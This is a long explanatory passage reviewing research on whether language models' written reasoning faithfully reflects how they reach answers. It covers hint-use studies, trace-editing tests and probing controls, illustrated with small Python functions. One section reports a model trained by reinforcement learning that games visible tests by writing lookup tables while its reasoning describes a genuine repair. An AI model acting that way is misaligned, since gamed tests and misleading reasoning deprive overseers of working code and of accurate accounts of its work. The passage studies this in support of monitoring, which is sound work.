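Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from a different experiment. They took reasoning that a model had written under a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If $x$ is the original question, $c$ the original reasoning, $c_h$ the reasoning written under the hint, and $p_h$ the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the effect carried by the reasoning is

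$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

With the professor hint, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

The line "2 + 4 = 6" includes only the even numbers in computing `total`, so it may carry the result of the loop's test without mentioning the loop. Whether to call this unfaithful depends on what the reader needs. The line is enough for checking the addition, but it omits the most important fact for someone asking why the model left out 1 and 3.

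### Clues that need written reasoning

METR found a situation in which models almost always reveal the clues they use. It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only problems that a model failed on all ten attempts, so a correct answer after seeing a clue was very unlikely to be a guess. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note attached to a code change, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, a model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

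The researchers also measured how often each model could solve each clue without written reasoning. They classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model's success rate was 1% or less. Across 21,272 responses involving such clues, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, they found at most three unfaithful cases, and even those were uncertain because the model might have solved the original problem instead.

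This result covers only material that was too hard for the model to use without mentioning it in its reasoning. When models were given easy clues, their reasoning often didn't mention them. One easy clue was a grading function, written in code, that returned true only for the correct option.

The result also depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. A response passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. A model could claim to have seen the numbers in a dream and still pass if it wrote out the calculation. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The prompt also pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

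For code, the condition separates `total` from `scramble`. A model can probably add the even numbers in a short list without writing anything, so METR's finding gives no reason to expect it to mention the code. But if a model gets `scramble(3, 20)` right, fails when it has to answer immediately, and writes reasoning that contains none of the intermediate values, it probably didn't run the program. It more likely remembered the answer or found it elsewhere in the prompt. This is the only case where missing reasoning is strong evidence that the model didn't execute the code, and even then the model may have used the code in some other way.

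An experimenter has to check the condition for each model, because one model may need to write out its working to use a hint that another can use without doing so. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models on hints that required some working. The simplest hints were sums such as (X + D) mod 4, where letters stood for numbers starting with A = 0. That is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to option C. Other hints used repeated calculations much like `scramble`, or multiplication of large numbers. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the multiplication hints by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

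Their main results agree with METR's. When given a simple hint, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. For complex hints, the difference was only 5 points. Most other models were also close to their no-hint baselines on complex hints. However, models followed complex hints less often overall, so they had less hint use to acknowledge.

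Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out a hint's calculation when they could have done it silently. Models may therefore write out calculations from habit as well as need, and further training could change the habit.

METR also found that a reader can sometimes detect an unmentioned source from a gap in the reasoning. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem and the model's response, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the clue-based answers and 96.2% of the genuine solutions. The genuine solutions came from easier problems, which may have helped o3 tell them apart. With code, such a gap shows that something outside the written steps contributed to the answer, but not whether it was the program's logic, its name or a remembered output.

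### A lookup table that the reasoning leaves out

The clearest coding example comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs. The model saw each program with several test assertions, lines that specify what the program should return for particular inputs. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on passing these visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the repair worked on other inputs.

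The model could earn the reward without repairing anything. Applied to `total`, the trick would look like this:

```python
def total(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 6
    if numbers == [5, 8]:
        return 8
```

This is a lookup table. It passes the two tests it copies and fails on nearly every other list. During training, the pass rate on visible tests rose to almost 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common as training went on.

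In one published example, the program should check whether a small grid appears inside a larger one, and the prompt forbids lookup tables. After ordinary training, the model repeatedly writes in its reasoning that the program doesn't handle an empty list, then proposes comparing the grids piece by piece and adding error handling. The reasoning never mentions the values in the assertions, but the final answer is a lookup table built from them.

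We can see that the model used the assertions because their inputs and outputs are in its answer. They supplied the whole table, but the reasoning omits them and discusses the faulty program, which contributed almost nothing. Anyone who judged use by what the reasoning mentions would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the program and ignored the assertions. This mistake would be harder to catch in output prediction, because an answer of 6 looks the same whether it came from the loop or from an assertion.

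Jia and colleagues then tried four changes to training. They left the model's attempts and rewards alone and altered only how it learned from them:

| Change | Effect during each update | How often the reasoning showed the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Almost never |
| Gradient Mask | Blocks the learning signal that passes directly between answer and prompt | Almost never |
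| Update Mask | Stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt | Much more often |
| CoT Gradient | Lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | Disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt | Much more often |

The Update Mask is the easiest to understand because it stops the answer from drawing on the assertions directly during an update. The answer then has to get their values through the reasoning, so the update favours attempts that write the table there first. The Gradient Mask targets the same connections, and it isn't clear why it failed. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and a language-model judge gave results consistent with the original search for lookup code.

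All of these versions learned to write lookup tables, so the training changes mainly affected disclosure. Two models can therefore depend on the same lines of a prompt but differ almost completely in whether their reasoning shows it. Ordinary training can also reduce disclosure. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints and then tested it with wrong ones, its reasoning acknowledged the hints less and less as training progressed. With CoT Gradient, it continued to acknowledge them.

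Even the improved disclosure was limited, because the measure counted a lookup table as disclosed if its code appeared in the reasoning, whatever the surrounding text said about it. In the grid example, the models trained with CoT Gradient and FACT wrote the table in their reasoning but introduced it as a corrected version of the program. A reader would have to check the code to see that the model had written a lookup table instead of fixing the bug.

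## If the reasoning traces the code, does the answer depend on that trace?

Omitting the code from the reasoning is weak evidence that a model didn't use it, and including it is weak evidence that the model did. For `total` on [1, 2, 3, 4], a model might write:

```
n = 1: odd, result stays 0
n = 2: even, result becomes 2
n = 3: odd, result stays 2
n = 4: even, result becomes 6
Answer: 6
```

Every line is correct, but the model may have reached the answer 6 before writing the first one. Researchers test whether the reasoning affects the answer by changing the reasoning and keeping the question the same.

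### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tampered with the reasoning of an Anthropic model in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there.
- They had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, to remove any information hidden in the exact phrasing.
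- They replaced the reasoning with dots.

The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests. Its reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The order was almost the same when the tests were ranked by how much inserting mistakes into the reasoning affected the answers. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. Giving the model dots instead of reasoning didn't improve accuracy, although some later models do benefit from such filler.

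In one algebra question, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake clearly affected the answer, but nobody could have predicted 4.67% from it. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it.

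### A score that mostly measured accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also used a quicker measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They took frequent matches as a sign that the model didn't rely on its reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model matched more often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model, which suggested that larger models reason less faithfully.

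Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three families of open models. They found that some weak models tend to pick the same letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, so it seems to ignore that reasoning. When the researchers put the options in a different order for each condition, the score fell by as much as 73 percentage points. That largest drop came from a model with only 70 million parameters, so it is an extreme example of how the measure can fail.

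With the options reordered, the score tracked accuracy very closely ($R^2 = 0.91$). Much of this correlation arises because two correct answers to the same question always match. If a model's accuracy is $a$ both with and without reasoning, its answers must match on at least $2a - 1$ of the questions. At 90% accuracy, at least 80% of them match, even if the model always takes its answer from its reasoning when it reasons.

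The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that uses it but could manage without.

### Edits with one correct consequence

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer, so the effect of editing a step is predictable. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. If the model marks seven items true and a researcher changes one of them to false, the grade should fall from 7 to 6. Any other grade means the model didn't follow the edited checklist. This applies a flip-to-target test to the reasoning instead of the program.

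For code, the steps are an execution trace, which lists the value of each variable as the program runs. The programs come from CRUXEval, and the paper illustrates the test with a very short one:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

When asked for `f(3)`, the model writes a trace in which `y` is 4 and answers 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7 and put the edited trace at the start of the model's reply, followed by "Final Answer:", so the model only has to supply the value. It answers 7 × 2 = 14 if it uses the trace, or 8 if it works from the function and the input instead.

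They call this a counterfactual test and use it when the model's own trace was correct. When the trace was wrong, they ran a correction test. For example, one function converts text to upper case and adds an exclamation mark. Given "hi", the model left the text in lower case in its trace and answered "hi!". With a corrected trace, it should answer "HI!". Success on this test is weaker evidence that the answer depends on the trace, because the function also gives "HI!" and the model may simply have read it correctly the second time.

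Let $C$ be the fixed rule, $m$ the model's own steps and $y$ its answer, and let $m^*$ and $y^*$ be the steps and answer after the edit. Three scores follow from these:

$$F_{\text{own}} = \Pr[y = C(m)], \quad F_{\text{edited}} = \Pr[y^* = C(m^*)], \quad F_{\text{both}} = \Pr[y = C(m) \text{ and } y^* = C(m^*)]$$

The table gives the averages for the 12 open models in the main experiment, calculated from the published scores.

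| Task | Written steps | Answer fits own steps | Answer fits edited steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Execution trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the difference between $F_{\text{own}}$ and $F_{\text{both}}$, and conclude that models treat written steps as useful context but don't reliably base their answers on them. That difference is a harsh measure because $F_{\text{both}}$ can never exceed $F_{\text{own}}$ and falls below it whenever a model makes a few random errors. A fairer comparison, between $F_{\text{own}}$ and $F_{\text{edited}}$, shows that editing the steps made little difference in chemistry, and that models followed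 edited queries more often than their own. The drop was larger for code, from 46% to 30%.

The averages for code also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer fits own trace | Answer fits edited trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 71% | 74% | 17% |

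Among these three Qwen models, the larger ones predicted outputs better but followed edited traces less. We would expect this if the larger models can work out the answer from the function and rely on that more than on the trace. The Llama models don't fit the pattern, because the 70B model followed more edits than the 8B one.

A low score doesn't mean that the model kept its old answer, because it may have given neither 8 nor 14, or written something the grading program couldn't read. Unreadable answers seem to have been a problem on some of the other tasks. Llama 3.2 3B scored zero on all three measures for statements about a table. Qwen 3 235B's accuracy at checking claims fell to 0% under one prompt, although guessing between the two possible verdicts would have got about half of them right.

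The models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues infer that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the two tests used different questions. The correction test included only questions where a model had already made a mistake, and these were probably harder, so the direction of the edit may not explain the difference.

It is also unclear whether the model should follow the edited trace. The user asked what `f(3)` returns, and 3 + 1 is not 7, so a careful programmer who saw `y = 7` in the trace might well ignore it and answer 8. To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the task, the researchers told them that someone might have altered the trace and that the trace took priority over everything else. This made almost no difference on code. Qwen 3 8B stayed at 30% on the stricter measure, $F_{\text{both}}$, and Llama 3.1 8B rose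 from 22% to 25%. Training the two models to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the scores to 37% and 34%, though Llama's result varied a lot between training runs.

### Why an external tool closes most of the gap

In another experiment, eight models each wrote their steps and passed them to a tool, which applied the fixed rule and returned the answer. When the steps were edited, the model had to pass the edited version to the tool. In most cases, the gap between $F_{\text{own}}$ and $F_{\text{both}}$ shrank to less than 3 points.

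This works because the model only has to copy the steps, and the tool now draws the conclusion from them. Small models still had trouble with the chemistry checklists, apparently because they couldn't reliably write the tool call.

Somov and colleagues generally attribute the problems without the tool to the difficulty of applying the rule, but for code they say that capable models bypassed the trace and computed the answer from the function. With the tool, the model can neither miscalculate the last step nor substitute its own answer, so the tool's success can't show which explanation is right. Bypassing seems more plausible for the larger Qwen models, which should have no trouble doubling a 7. Some gaps in this experiment also don't match the main results. For Qwen 3 8B on factual claims, the gap without the tool is 63 points in this experiment and 41 in the main results, so the direction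 of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Accuracy on code also fell with the tool, from 40% to 30% on average and from 71% to 58% for Qwen 3 235B. If the models had been getting their answers from their traces, a tool that applied the rule perfectly should have done at least as well. The drop suggests that they had been getting some of their correct answers from somewhere else, most likely the function itself. Faulty tool calls may explain part of the drop, because the model had to reproduce the whole trace as a single string.

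An external tool can therefore guarantee that the answer depends on the trace, but it can't guarantee that the trace is right.

### The same edit applied to `total`

To test the trace of `total`, an experimenter could change the running sum after the second number from 2 to 5, carry the 5 forward, and stop before the last number:

```
n = 1: odd, result stays 0
n = 2: even, result becomes 5
n = 3: odd, result stays 5
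Answer:
```

A model that continues from the trace adds the remaining 4 and answers 9. One that starts again from the list answers 6, and one that copies the last number it reads answers 5. Stopping the trace early matters because its last line would otherwise contain the answer, and the model could copy that line without using any of the others.

An answer of 9 shows that the model used the running sum, but not that it applied the loop's test to the final number, because the name `total` also suggests adding the 4. As with edits to the program, the experimenter needs many examples and some harmless rewordings of the trace, such as "is now 2" for "becomes 2". If the rewordings change the answers too, the model is just unstable.

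The edit also has to be made in the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same instruction in the user's message and in the model's reasoning. The model treated it as the user's request in the first case and as its own decision in the second. This limits what outsiders can test, because companies such as OpenAI don't let users see or edit their models' raw reasoning.

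### Studies that seem to disagree

Other experiments give very different impressions of how much reasoning matters. Hao and colleagues inserted new thoughts into the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) removed one sentence at a time. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) put an error into one step and deleted everything after it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examined activations while models did arithmetic.

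| Study | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen 3 models | Lists of five famous people or things | Inserted thoughts made an expected item 73 to 92 points less common |
| Kudo and colleagues | Nine open models, 3 to 34 billion parameters | Short chains of sums | Answers depended on the reasoning far more than on the question |
| Ye and colleagues | Three open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Brackets, logic puzzles, school maths | Late steps often had little influence |
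| Basu and Chakraborty | 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Film reviews, school maths, medicine and others | For most general-purpose models, removing a sentence rarely changed the answer |

Inserting thoughts into the reasoning has the largest effects. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models normally include Einstein in over 99% of lists. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the thought that it must avoid Einstein because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the frequency of the expected item fell by 73 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 92 points for both Qwen models. With milder reasons, such as pseudoscientists having misused Einstein's name, it fell by 56 points for DeepSeek-R1.

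These results show that text in the reasoning can control an answer, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The thought contained an instruction about what to leave out, and the question had no correct answer that could conflict with it. A false value in a trace is not an instruction, and the model can check it against the code.

The arithmetic study uses problems closer to code, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Kudo and colleagues trained probes to read the values of A and B from the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was right 18% of the time before the reasoning began and at least 97% of the time once it was under way. Replacing activations at the reasoning tokens often changed the final answer, while replacing them at the question tokens had little effect. Each reasoning step depended mainly on the few steps before it.

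On these problems, the models did seem to compute the answer as they wrote. But they were fairly small, and worked examples in the prompt showed them how to write out every step. GPT-6 Astra, which can link four or five facts without writing anything, might well have computed the value of A before it starts writing.

Ye and colleagues used a finer measure than whether the answer changes. They compared the model's score for the correct token with its score for the best wrong one, and calculated how much of this lead disappeared after an error:

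$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{lead}_{\text{clean}} - \text{lead}_{\text{error}}}{|\text{lead}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

On school maths problems, an error in the written steps removed about 96% of the correct answer's lead for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On the logic puzzles, errors made Gemma 2 9B more confident in the correct answer, increasing its lead by 52%. Gemma solved 99% of those puzzles, apparently without needing its written steps.

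The paper reports that influence peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning and then falls, but its table shows a much less regular pattern. Influence peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8 in maths, and at step 9 or 11 of 12 with brackets. On the logic puzzles, it peaked at the last step for two of the three models, with no decline afterwards. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a late step that the model ignores from one that comes after the earlier steps have already settled the answer.

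Basu and Chakraborty provide the main evidence for decorative reasoning in frontier models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence from its reasoning changed the verdict 0.1% of the time. In school maths, it changed the answer 8.8% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 14.8% for film reviews and 4.8% for maths. Film reviews are an easy case because a model needs little analysis to recognise a phrase like "very, very slow" as negative.

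OpenAI's o4-mini had by far the highest figure for reviews, at 88%, and the paper presents it as a model that genuinely reasons. This result is doubtful because o4-mini reached its original verdict only 1.6% of the time when given just one sentence of its reasoning, while guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Most replies therefore probably contained no readable verdict, and the removal test would have counted those as changed answers. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the same reviews when it had to answer directly, which suggests a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1-32B's 91% in maths doesn't show this warning sign, because a guessed number is rarely right.

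Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the model has another way to get the answer. The small models in the arithmetic study probably had none, so they depended heavily on the steps. GPT-5.4 can judge a film review directly from its text, without written steps. Code falls between these cases, since a strong model's answer may not depend on its trace of `total` but probably does depend on its trace of 20 steps of `scramble`.

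### How a used step can look unused

Deleting a single sentence is a poor test when the reasoning repeats itself. Suppose a model traces `total` on [2, 4, 1, 3]. The running sum is 2, then 6, 6 and 6, because the last two numbers are odd. If the model takes its answer from the trace, deleting any one of the three lines containing 6 will not change that answer. Each line looks unnecessary, but the model would have nothing to copy if all three were deleted.

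Something similar probably happened with DeepSeek-V3.2. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, written reasoning raised its accuracy in school maths by 55 points, but removing one sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. They conclude that the reasoning helps through its structure rather than its content. A simpler explanation is that the content matters but is repeated, or that the model can easily rebuild a missing sentence from the ones around it.

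They also offer a mathematical argument against redundancy, but it doesn't rule redundancy out. If a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, they say, removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so at most $1/k$ of removals should change the answer. They conclude that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 separate routes to judging a film review, which is absurd. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. And if each route is enough by itself, as they assume, a model with only two would never change its answer when one step is removed, because one route always survives.

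Self-correction causes the same kind of error. A model may read `y = 7`, notice that 3 + 1 is 4, and answer 8. It then gets the same score as a model that never read the trace, even though it read the trace closely. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes, the model kept writing afterwards, so a reader could sometimes see it correct them. *Breaking the Chain* required the model to answer at once, so a reader couldn't see any correction.

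An experimenter can make silent correction much harder by choosing a program that the model can't run in its activations and keeping the altered trace consistent after the change. The normal trace of `scramble(3, 4)` is 10, 101, 112, and the answer is 437. If the experimenter changes 101 to 102 and recalculates the next line, the trace becomes 10, 102, 315, and the answer that follows from it is 344, so the only wrong step is the one from 10 to 102.

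In a 20-step trace, the experimenter could change the value on line 5, recalculate lines 6 to 19 and ask for the final value, after checking that the change alters it. To give the original answer, the model would have to correct line 5 and recalculate the 15 values that follow without writing them down. If it instead gives the new answer across many starting numbers, its answer almost certainly depends on the trace.

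No edit to the trace of `total` can be as decisive, because the model can always recompute the sum from the list. If it still answers 6 after an edit changes the running sum to 5, it used the code rather than the trace when the two disagreed. The code and the original trace both give 6, so the model could have taken its original answer from either one.

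## Does finding the program's values inside the model show that it uses them?

Suppose a model answers 6 for `total` on [1, 2, 3, 4] and writes no trace that anyone could edit. An experimenter can still look for the program's values in the model's activations. Finding the running sums 2 and 6 there would not show that the model ran the loop, because a model can hold a value without using it, and sometimes the value comes from the method of reading the activations rather than from the model.

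### How a probe learns to read a value

To build a probe for the value that `total` returns, an experimenter runs the model on thousands of different lists and saves its activation at one layer and token position each time. Running the function in Python supplies the right label for each list. The experimenter then fits a simple classifier that turns the activation $h$ into a probability for every possible value:

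$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible value, and $b$ is a list of constants. The probe is linear because each value's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the right labels get high probabilities, while the language model stays unchanged. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new lists.

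High probe accuracy shows that the activation contains enough information to work out the value, but not whether the model or the probe calculated it. Suppose the activation only records which numbers are in the list, each in its own component. A linear probe can calculate the sum of the even numbers, $x$, with a weighted sum that counts each even number at its full value and each odd number as zero. If it then gives each candidate answer $s$ the score $sx - s^2/2$, the score is highest when $s = x$. This probe would be right every time, even if the model had never run the loop.

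A linear probe could compute `total` by itself, even though researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to solve a task alone. A probe for `scramble` would give better evidence, at least on starting numbers that weren't in its training data, because a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which can't repeatedly square a number and take remainders.

### Random labels as a control

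In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned those labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They call the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

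| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, so that accuracy alone is little help in judging how much each one learned by itself. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise labels.

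Later papers disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a random label depends only on the word, whereas a real one can depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it look unselective. Because its other results pointed the opposite way, the paper questions whether random labels isolate what the probe learns.

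For code, the first objection matters more. A probe on `total` might do the addition itself, and a test of memorisation doesn't measure whether it does.

### Changing what the commands mean

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for programs. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The language had five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the grids the program should produce from them, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

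Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote each command and trained probes to predict from them the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe might succeed because the model tracks the robot, or because the activations only record the commands so far and the probe has learned to carry them out. To separate these explanations, they kept the activations and changed the meaning of the commands. In one version, "turn left" meant right and "turn right" meant left. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

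The table gives their combined score for the robot's current state, which is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings reassigned more drastically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the wrong meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the true states. The last column may make the effect look larger than it is. In the original language, the two marker commands don't move or turn the robot, so a probe can ignore them. After the drastic reassignment, every command moves or turns it, which makes the state harder to work out even from a perfect list of commands. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and it lowered the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points.

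Even that comparison may slightly favour the original meanings. The prompt includes the correct final grids, which give direct clues to the robot's true path, while a probe for the swapped path would have to mirror those clues before using them. The small drop is therefore moderate evidence that this model tracks the robot. The score of about 80 is weak evidence, because the two-layer network scored almost the same when it predicted a path the robot never took.

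The same control exposed a misleading score about a fifth of the way through training. At that point, the model wrote the same program for every task, consisting of nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moved, so its state was easy to predict and the probes seemed to do well. They did equally well with left and right swapped, so they had no advantage over the control.

The probes' scores also rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs. But many abilities improve during training, so this correlation doesn't show that the model used the states to choose its commands.

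### Readable before usable

Chen and colleagues compared what a probe can read from an activation with what the model can do with that activation. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers and randomly chosen names, so helpful names and memorization should explain little of the accuracy. Each prompt contained a program followed by the unfinished comment `# The value of result is "`, and the model had to supply the digit immediately. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, most closely.

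At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to choose among the ten digits and an eleventh option, "no single digit". They trained the eleventh option on similar programs with longer answers. They say the answer reaches Availability at the first layer where the probe gets it right.

Their other test, context-stripped decoding, replaces the probe with the model's own later layers:

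1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the activation at the last token after a chosen layer, say layer 12.
2. Start a new run on the unfinished comment alone, without the program.
3. After layer 12 of this run, replace the last token's activation with the saved one.
4. Let layers 13 to 28 finish, and record the score for each digit.
5. Subtract the scores that the comment alone produces without any replacement.

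In symbols, with $z$ for the scores before softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z_{\text{replaced}} - z_{\text{comment alone}})$$

The comment alone strongly favours the digit 1, so without the subtraction, an empty activation could appear to contain the answer 1. The researchers repeat the procedure for every layer. An answer reaches Readiness at the first layer where both this test and the probe give the right digit.

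In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Readiness came an average of 10.7 layers after Availability, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. Chen and colleagues call this interval Brewing. Their definition doesn't allow Readiness to come before Availability, which partly guarantees a gap. But when they compared the two tests separately, the probe was right no later than the model's own layers in 74.2% of cases.

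On these figures, if a probe found the right answer at layer 8, the later layers typically couldn't yet have produced that answer from the same activation without going back to the code. A successful probe was therefore a poor sign that the model had finished computing the answer.

Early Availability also may not mean that the model had calculated anything. One group of programs only passes a digit along unchanged, so the answer is already written in the code, and a probe may succeed by detecting that digit. These programs had the earliest Availability, at about 10% of the depth. In the arithmetic programs, going from two steps to four hardly changed the layer at which the probe first succeeded. A longer calculation should usually take more layers, so in some of these early successes the probe may have been right by chance or may have estimated the answer itself from the numbers in the code.

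Luck doesn't explain the whole gap. When the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row, it stayed at around 10 layers.

### What Readiness leaves out

Context-stripped decoding removes both the program's text and the activations at its tokens, where the model may have stored intermediate results. A model could run the loop at those tokens and fetch the result only in a late layer. Chen and colleagues would then record late Readiness, even though the model had used the program throughout.

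A second test left the program in place but prevented the question's tokens from drawing on it after a chosen layer. Accuracy varied across layers almost as it did in the main test, with a correlation of 0.978, so moving activations to another prompt probably didn't distort the results. But the second test also blocks late fetching, so it can't rule out late fetching as an explanation.

The test missed how the model reached some right answers. In 8,255 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's runs, the answer never reached Readiness, but the model's final answer was still right in 17.7% of them, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Of these runs, the model got 41.1% right when the program only passed a digit along and the probe had found the answer.

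### Four ways a calculation can end

Comparing the two tests with the final answer gives four outcomes. The last two columns show how often each occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for programs with a loop and for the same calculations written out line by line. Both columns exclude the 1.6% of programs in each group where the probe never found the answer.

| Outcome | What happens | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
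| Resolved | The answer reaches Readiness and the model gives it | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Overprocessed | The answer reaches Readiness but the model gives a wrong one | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Misresolved | No Readiness, and the late layers favour one wrong digit | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Unresolved | No Readiness, and the late layers favour no digit strongly | 23.8% | 34.9% |

Overprocessed cases are the most surprising, because the model seems to have had the right answer and lost it. Some may be false alarms, since both tests need to be right at only one layer. To check, Chen and colleagues took the activation from the layer where Readiness began and mixed it back in two layers later, at 30% strength. This corrected 47.8% of a sample of these wrong answers, on average across the six kinds of program. It also made 4% to 40% of the right answers wrong, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to correct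 nearly half of the errors. So many of these models' mistakes seem to happen after a usable answer has formed.

The outcomes also distinguish failures that look the same in the model's output. When the arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, the share of resolved cases fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and overprocessed cases, in which the model lost an answer it could have used, rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When programs had three nested function calls instead of one, resolved cases fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but this time unresolved cases, in which the answer never became usable, rose from 19.1% to 57.4%.

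### Loops and unrolled loops

The matched programs differed only in how they wrote the repetition. Here is a pair in the same style, in which `x` starts at 3 and `y` at 4:

```python
# Loop
for i in range(3):
    x, y = y, x + 1

# Unrolled
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
```

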